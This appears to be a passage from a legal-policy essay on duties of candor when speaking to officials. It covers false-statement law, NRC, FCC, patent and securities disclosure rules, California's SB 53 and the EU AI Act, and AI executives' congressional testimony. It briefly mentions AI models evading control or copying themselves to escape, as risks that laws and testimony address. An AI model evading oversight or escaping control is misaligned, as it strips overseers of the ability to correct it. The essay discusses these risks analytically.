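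The concealment convictions failed because prosecutors could not show that Safavian had a legal duty to disclose, which both sides agreed the crime requires. Prosecutors cited general ethics rules for federal employees and a supposed principle that anyone who starts answering the government must disclose all relevant facts. The court rejected both arguments. It held that a duty must come from a specific requirement to disclose specific information, because people need fair warning of what is criminal, and that section 1001 does not make them choose "between saying everything and saying nothing." The court ordered a new trial on the remaining charges, and a second jury convicted Safavian of obstruction and false statements in December 2008.

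A developer that stays silent about failed tests in a voluntary comment therefore does not commit criminal concealment unless some other law required it to report them. A later case makes this slightly less certain. In 2019 prosecutors charged Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, over his answers to the Justice Department unit that registers foreign agents. The judge in *USA vs Gregory Craig* distinguished *Safavian*, noting that Craig had answered the unit's questions to persuade it that he did not have to register. She found that he had a duty to disclose, though a jury then acquitted him. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) advises companies to check their voluntary disclosures to agencies for missing information that they may be legally required to include.

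The other case concerned David Bowser, a congressman's chief of staff whom the Office of Congressional Ethics had investigated. In *United States of America v. David G. Bowser* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that section 1505 did not cover obstructing that office. But it rejected Bowser's argument that he could not be guilty of concealment because cooperation was voluntary. Point of Order's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws to OCE Investigations* (2020) explains that the court held that even a voluntary review may impose a duty to disclose.

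The most recent authority favors speakers. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed the balance and said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. Prosecutors charged him under section 1014, which forbids false statements meant to influence certain lenders and agencies. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a ban on "false" statements does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The Court gave the example of a surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. It reasoned that Congress refers to misleading statements when it wants to ban them, and cited, among other examples, the definition of "corruptly" for obstruction.

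The ruling concerned a different section, and section 1001 also forbids "fictitious" and "fraudulent" statements, so a prosecutor could still try to argue that the ruling does not apply to it. That argument looks difficult to win. The Justice Department's manual already says, in *912. Falsity*, that a misleading statement generally cannot support a conviction under section 1001 unless it is also false, except for half-truths when the speaker has a duty to tell the truth, as in a sworn deposition before an agency. The Supreme Court left some room for context. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000, the balance with interest.

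### Perjury by omission

Robbins thinks *Bronston* lets sophisticated witnesses escape, and wants Congress to change the perjury law. His draft would punish a person under oath who knowingly gives "false, misleading, or incomplete testimony" intending to obstruct the discovery of the truth. He takes the wording partly from South Carolina, which already forbids willfully misleading or incomplete testimony, and partly from Oklahoma.

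Robbins mainly argues that follow-up questions can fail because an incomplete answer may look complete. In his example, a witness asked to name everyone in a room names three of the four people there, and the lawyer has no reason to ask again. (That answer may already be perjury, since the Supreme Court said much the same about the man who went into the store 50 times.) Robbins also points out that people can already commit obstruction, and sometimes the crime of false statements, by leaving things out.

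The Court's objections in *Bronston* apply to Robbins's proposal too. Witnesses would have to guess how much a questioner wanted to know, and a jury would have to decide whether they had guessed in good faith. Robbins replies that the prosecution would still have to prove intent, which juries infer in most criminal trials. This answers the worry about honest mistakes fairly well. It does less to justify the word "incomplete", since nearly every answer leaves something out. Robbins says that materiality would remain an element, but his draft applies the word "material" only to written and recorded information, not to testimony.

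The proposal also would not cover testimony to Congress. Robbins opens with Kavanaugh's answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his draft applies only to proceedings before courts and grand juries, or ancillary to them. Extending it to legislative hearings, where witnesses argue about policy, would add the risk that an administration could prosecute witnesses whose emphasis it disliked.

### California's rule for lobbyists

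California comes closer to banning selective emphasis. Section 86205 of its Government Code, part of the Political Reform Act of 1974, forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms to "deceive or attempt to deceive" state officials about any material fact pertinent to pending or proposed legislation or administrative action. On its face, this covers a lobbyist who tells an Assembly member about five passed tests and hides five failures. The rule applies even if the lobbyist is not under oath and there is no investigation.

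But the rule applies only to lobbyists and lobbying firms. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist if he spends at least a third of his paid time in a month communicating directly with officials to influence their decisions. A chief executive who signs one letter to the governor would not count, and the rule does not name the companies that employ lobbyists. The same misleading sentence would therefore break the law if a developer's lobbyist sent it, but not if its chief scientist did.

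The state's Fair Political Practices Commission can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and a knowing or willful violation is a misdemeanor. It is unclear whether anyone has ever paid a penalty for deceiving an official under this rule. The commission's best-known lobbying case, which ended in a $133,500 penalty against Kevin Sloat's firm in 2014, concerned improper gifts and campaign contributions. Deception is harder to prove than a gift because the commission would need to show what the lobbyist knew. The official would also have to discover the deception and complain.

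### Contempt of parliament

In Britain and Australia, the legislature can itself punish a witness who misleads it. The House of Commons can treat deliberately misleading a committee as contempt, whether or not the witness is under oath. In 2016 its Committee of Privileges found that Colin Myler and Tom Crone, the former editor and legal manager of the *News of the World*, had misled a committee investigating phone hacking there. Most of the findings concerned false answers, but the committee also faulted Crone for the impression he gave of how much confidentiality had mattered in a settlement with one of the victims, which is closer to selective emphasis. The House, which has not fined anyone since 1666, formally admonished both men.

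A 1988 resolution of Australia's Senate sets a more precise rule. Witnesses must not give evidence that they know to be "false or misleading in a material particular", or that they do not believe on reasonable grounds to be substantially true. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows up to six months in prison, and set maximum fines of $5,000 for a person and $25,000 for a company. Conduct is punishable only if it improperly interferes with parliament's work, or is intended or likely to do so.

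These rules would have applied to Bronston's answer if he had given it to a committee. They also let politicians judge witnesses without a jury, including witnesses who may have embarrassed them, which is one reason to prefer mild penalties. The US Congress also has a contempt power, but mostly uses it against people who refuse to appear, answer or hand over documents.

### Why lobbying gets more latitude

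The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and American courts are wary of punishing people for how they do it. The main result is the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, decided in 1961, railroads had hired a public relations firm to turn the public and officials against the trucking industry. The firm placed material under the names of seemingly independent groups, and the campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost. The Court found the methods unethical but held that antitrust law does not regulate political campaigning. The second case, in 1965, confirmed that companies may jointly lobby officials even if their aim is to hurt competitors. Courts have since applied the doctrine to some other civil claims.

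The protection is weaker in courts and in agency proceedings that resemble them. In 1972 the Supreme Court said that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" lose their immunity in adjudication. A judge decides on a limited record and depends on the parties for the facts, while legislators hear from many sides, may vote for reasons unrelated to any one claim, and can change the law later if someone misled them. Proving that a particular lie changed a vote would also be hard, and the threat of lawsuits might deter honest petitioners.

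None of this creates a constitutional right to lie to officials. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed a libel suit over letters to President Reagan to proceed, and a legislature can still pass a law against deceiving it, within the limits of the First Amendment. The argument for tolerance also assumes that officials have other sources of information. In the 1990s the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulators research on cleaner gasoline. It said it considered the data non-proprietary but did not disclose that it was seeking a patent based on the research. The regulators adopted standards that overlapped with the patent. An administrative judge dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's entire case against Unocal, partly because of *Noerr-Pennington*. The Commission reinstated the complaint in 2004, giving weight to how much the regulators had depended on Unocal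 for the facts. Unocal settled the next year by agreeing to stop enforcing its patents, so no court ruled on the Commission's reasoning. An agency that relies on an AI developer's unpublished test results is similarly dependent on the developer.

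## Fields with stricter duties of candor, and the new AI statutes

In several regulated fields, American law already requires more than literal truth from people who deal with officials. Broadcasters and patent applicants can break the rules by leaving out a fact, and a reactor operator can break its rules even if it believes everything it says. California, New York and the European Union have recently passed AI laws that penalize misleading statements, but only some of these laws apply to what a developer tells a legislator about a bill.

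### Nuclear licensing

In the late 1960s the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) began applying for licenses to build four nuclear reactors at North Anna, Virginia. A geological fault ran beneath the site, and the company gave its regulator some wrong or incomplete information about faulting there. In 1975 a licensing board within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found 12 material false statements and fined VEPCO $60,000. The fine was part of the most severe penalty in the board's 13-year history, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). Appeals within the NRC eventually reduced the count to seven false statements and the fine to $32,500.

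In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld the NRC's penalty against VEPCO even though all the parties agreed that the company had believed its statements and none accused it of intending to deceive. The governing statute allowed penalties for "any material false statement" in a license application. The NRC interpreted this to cover statements the company did not know were false, as well as "silence regarding issues of major importance to licensing decisions." It treated a fact as material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing their job.

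In a separate proceeding, the agency's appeal board found the site stable despite the fault and ruled that VEPCO could build there without undue risk. The company's silence was still material because the staff needed to know about the fault to judge whether it was dangerous. The NRC was more lenient about opinions. It cleared VEPCO on two charges over a consultant's opinion because the consultant had investigated adequately and sincerely held that opinion.

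The criminal response to the same conduct was more lenient. In May 1977 the Justice Department finished a memorandum recommending against prosecuting VEPCO under section 1001, the false-statements statute, for failing to disclose the fault.

The North Anna Environmental Coalition, a citizens' group that took part in the case, wrote in 1978 that only its own efforts had made the fault public. If that is right, the strict duty alone was not enough to get the fault disclosed.

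The NRC has since written the duty of completeness into its regulations. Section 50.9, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires whatever an applicant or license holder gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects." A company that told the NRC about five passed tests but left out five failures could be in breach even if the omission was an honest error. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, repeats the requirement in a section of the same title.

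Section 50.9 also requires a company to notify the NRC, without being asked, within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety. A company violates this requirement only if it recognized the significance and did not report it. This protects honest companies from being judged in hindsight, but it also gives them less reason to look hard at a worrying result.

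### Broadcasting

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and regulates telephone and cable companies. In 2002 it proposed a rule on truthfulness, explaining in its notice on govinfo that it "relies heavily on the truthfulness and accuracy" of what people submit. The rule would have covered statements in every context, including those by people the FCC did not regulate, and would have penalized negligence as well as intent to deceive.

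The rule the FCC adopted in 2003, *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission* (section 1.17 of its regulations), is narrower. It covers license holders, applicants and people under investigation, among others. They may not intentionally leave out material information if the omission would make one of their factual statements misleading, but the rule does not cover other omissions. For written statements, they also need a reasonable basis for believing that what they say is correct and not misleading, so a company that never checked its facts can break the rule by accident.

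The FCC's rule applies when the agency investigates someone or decides a particular case, such as a license application, but not in general rulemaking. In its order, published on govinfo, the FCC says it still expects people to be truthful in rulemakings, but that these mostly involve wide-ranging policy discussions. It did not want to discourage participation by encouraging "collateral wrangling over the truthfulness of the parties' statements."

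The same reasoning would exempt most comment letters from AI developers. That seems right for opinions and predictions, but the reasoning is weaker for facts that only the company has. California's air regulators were writing a general rule when they relied on Unocal's research into cleaner gasoline, and they were no better able to check it than an official deciding on a license would be.

### Half-truths and silence in securities law

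Securities law similarly separates half-truths from pure omissions, as the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie* illustrates. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur kind. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a cap on sulfur in shipping fuel that would take effect in 2020, and the company did not discuss the cap in its public filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41%.

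An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids leaving out a material fact needed to make "the statements made" not misleading. Moab argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the risk. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, and that Moab had to identify a statement that the silence had made misleading. It contrasted the rule with a provision on registration statements, the documents companies file before selling shares to the public. That provision does create liability for leaving out facts that the law requires companies to disclose.

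In the ten-test example, a firm that told investors about the five passes would risk liability under Rule 10b-5(b) for hiding the failures, while a firm that never mentioned testing would not. A rule against half-truths therefore gives companies a reason to say nothing, unless another rule requires disclosure.

### Patents and the cost of over-disclosure

Patent law goes further than securities law in requiring people to volunteer unfavorable facts. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, usually with no opponent present. Section 1.56 of the patent regulations, reproduced and explained in the USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* (2017), requires everyone substantively involved in an application to disclose all information they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. The duty covers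 individuals such as inventors and lawyers, but not typists or the company itself. It lasts until the USPTO grants the patent or the applicant abandons the application.

Information counts as material if it would make a claim look unpatentable on its face, or if it contradicts a position the applicant takes. Applicants do not have to submit favorable evidence, such as the invention's commercial success. Someone who discovers that an earlier position was wrong, or inconsistent with their other statements, must promptly correct the record, even if they took the position before a different government agency. The USPTO once suspended a practitioner for four years for failing to correct a declaration.

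One example is a patent on blood-sugar test strips that the health company Abbott applied for in 1984. Examiners kept rejecting the application, partly because of an older Abbott patent, which said that the sensor had a protective membrane "optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood." In 1997 Abbott argued that its new sensor was different because it needed no membrane. Its research director swore that a skilled reader would not have understood the older patent to make the membrane optional. But two years earlier, Abbott's lawyers had told the European Patent Office that the same sentence was "unequivocally clear" and that the membrane was optional. They were answering a different objection, about a membrane that controls the flow of glucose. Abbott did not tell the American examiner about these statements.

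Abbott later accused competitors of infringing the patent, and a trial judge refused to enforce it because of the omission. In her separate opinion in *Therasense*, O'Malley quotes the trial judge's finding that the examiner "was unable to fend for himself" because he had no way of knowing what Abbott had left out. Abbott had interpreted the same sentence in two ways, which is harder to excuse than OpenAI's statements in Washington and Brussels, which were about different models and laws.

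When the full appeals court heard the case, in the Federal Circuit's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), the majority narrowed the penalty. Courts had sometimes inferred an intent to deceive from negligence, and had treated a fact as material if a reasonable examiner would probably consider it important. One serious omission made the entire patent unenforceable, a remedy that the court called the "atomic bomb" of patent law. This encouraged companies accused of infringement to search for omissions and applicants to disclose too much. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co* (2011), the majority complained that patent lawyers "regularly bury PTO examiners with a deluge of prior art references", meaning references to earlier inventions and publications, most of which had little value.

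The court now generally asks whether the USPTO would have refused the claim if it had known the undisclosed fact. Mondaq's *TheraSense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson & Co* notes an exception for egregious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit. The accused infringer must also prove a specific intent to deceive. The case went back to the trial judge, who applied the new test in 2012 and again refused to enforce Abbott's patent.

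Five judges dissented from the new test for materiality. Judge William Bryson, writing for four of them, agreed that applicants were swamping examiners with disclosures, but blamed this on the lack of a clear standard. He wanted to keep the USPTO's own definition of materiality because the agency knows best what its examiners need, and he thought the higher standard would give applicants too little incentive to follow the disclosure rules. The fifth, Judge Kathleen O'Malley, proposed a more flexible test and wanted to let courts choose a milder remedy for less serious misconduct. Milder remedies deal more directly with the severe penalty that drives over-disclosure, since applicants have less reason to over-disclose when a small omission carries a small penalty.

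Applicants continued to submit large amounts of information after the ruling. According to the USPTO (2024), they submit more than 50 items in about 13% of applications, and thousands or even tens of thousands in a few. The agency gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to read the large submissions, roughly the full working time of 40 people, at a cost of $10 million. These figures do not show whether the problem would have been worse under the old test. The USPTO probably contributes to the problem, since it advises applicants to consider submitting information in close cases.

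In 2006 the USPTO proposed requiring applicants who submitted more than 20 references to explain their relevance, but it dropped the idea. Since 2025 it has charged fees that start at $200 for more than 50 items and rise to $800 for more than 200. It also encourages applicants to highlight the most significant documents. That advice would suit AI developers too, because a committee that receives all of a company's test logs may overlook the five failures as easily as if the company had hidden them.

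### Lawyers when the other side is absent

Lawyers must not make false statements to a judge, but they can normally leave unfavorable facts for their opponents to find. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, makes an exception when the opponent is absent, for example when someone asks for an emergency order. In the text published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the lawyer must then tell the judge all known material facts that would allow an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse." *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge would otherwise depend wholly on the lawyer who appears.

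This duty covers pure omissions. If a model's safety were at issue, the lawyer for the firm in the ten-test example would have to disclose the five failures even if the judge never asked about testing.

Rule 3.9 requires lawyers who represent clients before legislatures, or before agencies that are making policy, to say that they are acting for a client. They must also follow Rule 3.3(a) through (c), which forbid knowingly false statements and require lawyers to correct their own earlier false statements of material fact. Rule 3.9 leaves out Rule 3.3(d), so a lawyer who testifies on a bill has no duty under these rules to volunteer adverse facts, even if nobody else in the room knows them.

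The omission makes sense for a public hearing, where opponents can speak, but less for a private meeting, which is more like a hearing with one side absent. The official comment on Rule 3.9 also limits the rule to official hearings and meetings at which the lawyer or client presents evidence or argument, so a private conversation with a legislator's staff may fall outside it altogether. California's weaker version only requires lawyers to disclose that they represent someone. None of these rules binds a chief executive or policy director who is not acting as a lawyer.

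### The AI statutes

The new AI laws differ mainly in which statements they cover and whether they punish silence.

| Law | Statements covered | Does silence count? | Testimony and letters on bills | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Any statement about catastrophic risk from the developer's models or how it manages that risk; for large developers, also compliance with their safety frameworks | Not under the ban, though other clauses require reports | Covered on its face, if on these subjects | $1 million per violation |
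| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Apparently much the same as in California | Much the same | Probably covered, on the same subjects | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models | Replies to the European Commission's requests for information | Yes, if the reply is incomplete | Not covered | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |
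| EU AI Act, other companies | Replies to requests from national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems | Yes, if the reply is incomplete | Not covered | Generally €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |

*California SB 53* (2025) bans "materially false or misleading" statements by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. Because the ban covers "misleading" statements, a developer cannot use the argument that succeeded in *Thompson*, where the federal statute banned only "false" ones.

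The ban does not specify a channel, so on its face it covers a letter to an Assembly member as well as a transparency report or a chief executive's interview. A developer could well violate it by telling a committee that its model had passed five tests for help with biological weapons while hiding that it had failed five others.

The subject matter is much narrower. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The ban does not cover misleading claims about jobs, copyright or what a bill would cost the industry. It also excludes most statements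 about whether a company supports regulation, the statements critics complain about most often. Nor does it directly cover what a trade association says on a developer's behalf, because the association is not itself a frontier developer.

Applying the ban to lobbying would probably also prompt a First Amendment challenge. California would have a reasonable reply, since the Constitution does not create a right to lie to officials, but a court might be less willing to let the state punish a statement that was true but misleading. Testimony to Congress would also raise the question of whether a state can police what witnesses say there.

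SB 53's ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith, but only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances." An executive who sincerely told a committee that the tests had gone well, without asking the testing team, might have acted in good faith but not reasonably. The law can therefore cover what Saul calls negligent misleading, which the federal false-statements statute does not cover.

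Legislators added this exception late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The exception seems fair, because without it a developer might be penalized for an honest and careful mistake about a poorly understood risk. Removing the audits probably weakened the ban more, because auditors could have compared a company's statements with its records.

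Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers also may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not face the fine. The law protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A policy employee who helped write a misleading letter would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

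SB 53 partly makes up for allowing silence by requiring disclosure elsewhere. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If it redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But a developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may file an amended report", whereas a patent applicant in a similar position must correct the record. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

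New York's RAISE Act had narrower language when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It forbade large developers to knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in or regarding" the documents the law required. A letter on a bill would have been covered only if it discussed those documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended version appears to have adopted California's wider ban. It keeps a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

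The EU AI Act is stricter about omissions but covers fewer channels. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. A developer with €10 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission must state in its request what information it wants and why, so the company has a fair idea of what a complete answer would include. The fines do not apply to information that companies volunteer, so they would not have covered OpenAI's 2022 white paper even if the Act had been in force.

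Authorities appear to have taken no public enforcement action under any of these clauses by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about how well developers have behaved, because SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models dated only from August, and New York's law was not due to take effect until January 2027. California's Attorney General does not have to publish yearly summaries of reports from developers' employees until January 2027.

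### What the strict regimes have in common

The strictest duties of candor mostly apply to people asking the state for something, such as a reactor license, a patent or a court order. These applicants usually know much more than the official does, and the official has a particular question to decide. A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new, so an applicant can tell that an earlier version matters. A legislator may vote on a bill for almost any reason, so a company would have much more trouble telling which of its facts she needed.

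The duty is also easier to enforce against applicants because they want something from the government. The NRC can revoke a license, and a court can refuse to enforce a patent. A developer that writes to a legislator is exercising a constitutional right to petition, which the state cannot revoke if the letter is misleading. American developers also do not generally need a license to train or release a frontier model, so there is usually no application for an agency to reject.

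The FCC's rule, section 1.17, suggests that superior knowledge has not usually been enough to justify a strict duty. A broadcaster knows as much about its own business during a general rulemaking as when it renews its license, but the rule applies only to the renewal. The FCC did extend the rule to people who express interest in a new FM or television channel, even though it adds channels by amending a regulation, presumably because these people want something specific for themselves. By this logic, a strict duty would cover a developer's report on a failed test but not its opinion of a bill. This distinction is hard to apply because the same comment letter often contains both.

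## Executives' testimony on regulation and on their own interests

Hearing transcripts let readers check both what officials asked and what witnesses answered. Sam Altman's testimony is a useful first example because he spoke to Congress about licensing powerful AI models in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and reversed his position.

### From licensing to testing

In his opening statement in May 2023, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. He was firmer later in the hearing, telling Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should be able to take away a developer's license. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three rules they would adopt if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Altman put a licensing agency first, then safety tests that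 a model must pass before deployment, then independent audits.

Two years later Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senators asked how government approval of models before release would position the United States in a global AI race, and he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with his message, reports that he was in Washington in June 2026 urging lawmakers to reject proposals for such approvals. He also urged them to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release.

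Altman still wants the government to test models, but he has dropped the part of his 2023 proposal that would have let it stop their release.

If changed circumstances explain this, they were probably political. Another party was in power by 2025, and Fortune (2025) describes a hearing about beating China, with largely friendly lawmakers. But Altman already had China in mind in 2023. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and he supported licensing anyway. Technical progress since then should also have strengthened his argument for licensing. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for "what these models are capable of today", but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Models are far more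 capable now than they were then.

Altman may also have changed his mind. After watching governments handle AI for two years, he could have decided that an approval process would be slow and that good testing would deliver most of the benefit. His steady support for testing fits this explanation. It would be more convincing with an account from him of what persuaded him, especially one from before the politics shifted.

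Critics will prefer the explanation that Altman's interests changed. In September 2024 OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that investors were concerned that Altman had no equity, and that he might be given some. OpenAI finished converting to a for-profit company in October 2025. In June 2026, within days of Altman's visit to Washington, it filed preliminary paperwork to go public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A company that hopes to sell shares has an obvious reason to oppose a rule that could block its next product.

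But self-interest explains the 2023 position nearly as well. Licensing can protect established companies, and Gary Marcus warned at the same hearing about rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman agreed that regulation should not burden startups. If self-interest can account for both support and opposition, the timing of the switch is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI's 2022 request for lighter rules in Europe is better evidence, since it suggests that the company's support for binding rules had limits even before the first hearing.

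The 2023 answers on licensing pass the three-part test unless someone can show that OpenAI privately doubted them at the time. The 2025 answer is harder to judge. Altman was asked how approvals would affect a race, which invited an answer about speed, and he gave one. He left out his own earlier testimony, but it was among the best-known statements to Congress about AI, so few senators can have been misled about it. They may still not have known his reasons.

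### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Altman's finances came up almost by accident in 2023. Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no: "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman replied that he did the work because he loved it.

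Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran until 2019. He was open about this elsewhere, and at a conference a month after the hearing he described it as an "immaterial" fraction of his original investment and joked about taking one share so that he would never have to answer the question again. According to Fortune (2023), he had taken the same position in a *New York Times* interview in March, before he testified. Marcus, who had sat beside him at the hearing, looked into the matter and wrote that December that the equity answer was "only half the truth" (quoted in Gruber 2026).

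In late 2024, Altman told an interviewer that he had once held a small stake in OpenAI through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia, and that he had since sold it. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims* reports that OpenAI called the investment minimal and said he had made it before joining the company full-time. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* notes that his holding through Y Combinator was already public but the one through Sequoia was not. If he sold the Sequoia stake before May 2023, it has no bearing on his answer to Kennedy.

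The question came up again in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Altman confirmed on the witness stand that he held an interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers then complained in a filing that the cross-examination was "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

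Altman clearly knew about the Y Combinator interest in 2023, and his answer suggested to Kennedy that he would gain nothing if OpenAI did well. Whether disclosing the interest would have changed that impression depends on how large it was. At a valuation of $150 billion, an indirect share of one part in 100,000 would be worth $1.5 million, a small sum for someone whose wealth *Forbes* puts at about $4 billion. On the evidence so far, his answer looks like a half-truth about a small interest. "No direct equity, and a little through an old fund" would have been accurate and only slightly longer.

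Altman's other investments seem more important. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) cites press estimates that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of startups that did business with OpenAI. He owned 7.6% of Reddit, and his stake gained $69 million when OpenAI announced a deal to train on Reddit's content. That deal came a year after the hearing, so it can't count against what he told Kennedy. His investment in Rain AI, a chip startup, might count against it. He had invested more than $1 million in the company, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent, which *Wired* later dated to 2019, to buy $51 million of its chips. Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, until 2024, although OpenAI says he had no financial interest in it.

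At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer produced a document listing Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026) had written to Altman the week before about possible conflicts of interest. The stakes were valued as of the end of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what he stood to gain in May 2023.

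Kennedy's question was a poor way to uncover Altman's financial interests, because he asked in passing about earnings, not investments. If he had asked whether Altman stood to gain, directly or indirectly, from OpenAI's success or its contracts, Altman would have had to mention both Y Combinator and Rain AI to answer honestly. Altman still bears some responsibility, because he volunteered the remark about doing the job for love, which made it sound as if money was not a factor. His motives also mattered to the senators. Cory Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain OpenAI's nonprofit structure, and Richard Blumenthal ended the hearing by praising a willingness to take part that he sensed was "genuine and authentic".

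### What witnesses said about danger

Blumenthal's question also contributed to Altman's evasive answer about his biggest nightmare, which Marcus caught. After quoting Altman's old warning about superhuman AI, Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". This was an implausible reading of a remark about humanity's survival, but Altman accepted it. When Blumenthal let him speak again, Altman said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

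Taken alone, the answer about jobs fails the test, because Altman held a much graver view than he gave, and a senator would have wanted to know it. He mostly corrected this during the rest of the hearing. He told Kennedy that regulators should test whether a model can copy itself and escape, and he told Senator Jon Ossoff that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for licensing. Near the end he said the senators should also spend time on the risks from more capable systems. He never said "extinction", but an attentive senator would have understood that he was worried about more than employment.

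His account of OpenAI's safety testing may have a more serious gap. Senator Chris Coons asked how the company decided that a model was safe enough to deploy. The question was clear, and only the company knew the answer. Altman said that a model "needs to meet a bar of safety" before release, and cited the months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4. Senator Warren's office, citing the *New York Times*, wrote in its letter that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then reversed itself.

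Microsoft ran the test in India, so Altman's statement about OpenAI's own releases could be literally true. But Coons wanted to know whether the process worked, and it would have been highly relevant that OpenAI's main partner had bypassed it. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the episode when he testified. He could probably have learned of it by asking the safety board, and it seems fair to expect a prepared witness to ask. If so, this omission was worse than the one about equity.

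Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee ten weeks after Altman. In his written testimony, he divided AI's risks into short, medium and long term and said he would concentrate on the medium term. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts and had found that existing models could supply some of the missing steps in making them, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all the steps within two or three years.

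Amodei left out which steps the models could help with, with good reason, because publishing them might help an attacker. He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials. He also largely set aside the risk of AI systems escaping human control. That October, he said on a podcast that he put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A senator would surely have found that figure material. But Amodei had announced what he was setting aside, and anyone on the panel could have asked about it, so the omission was much closer to open advocacy than to selective emphasis.

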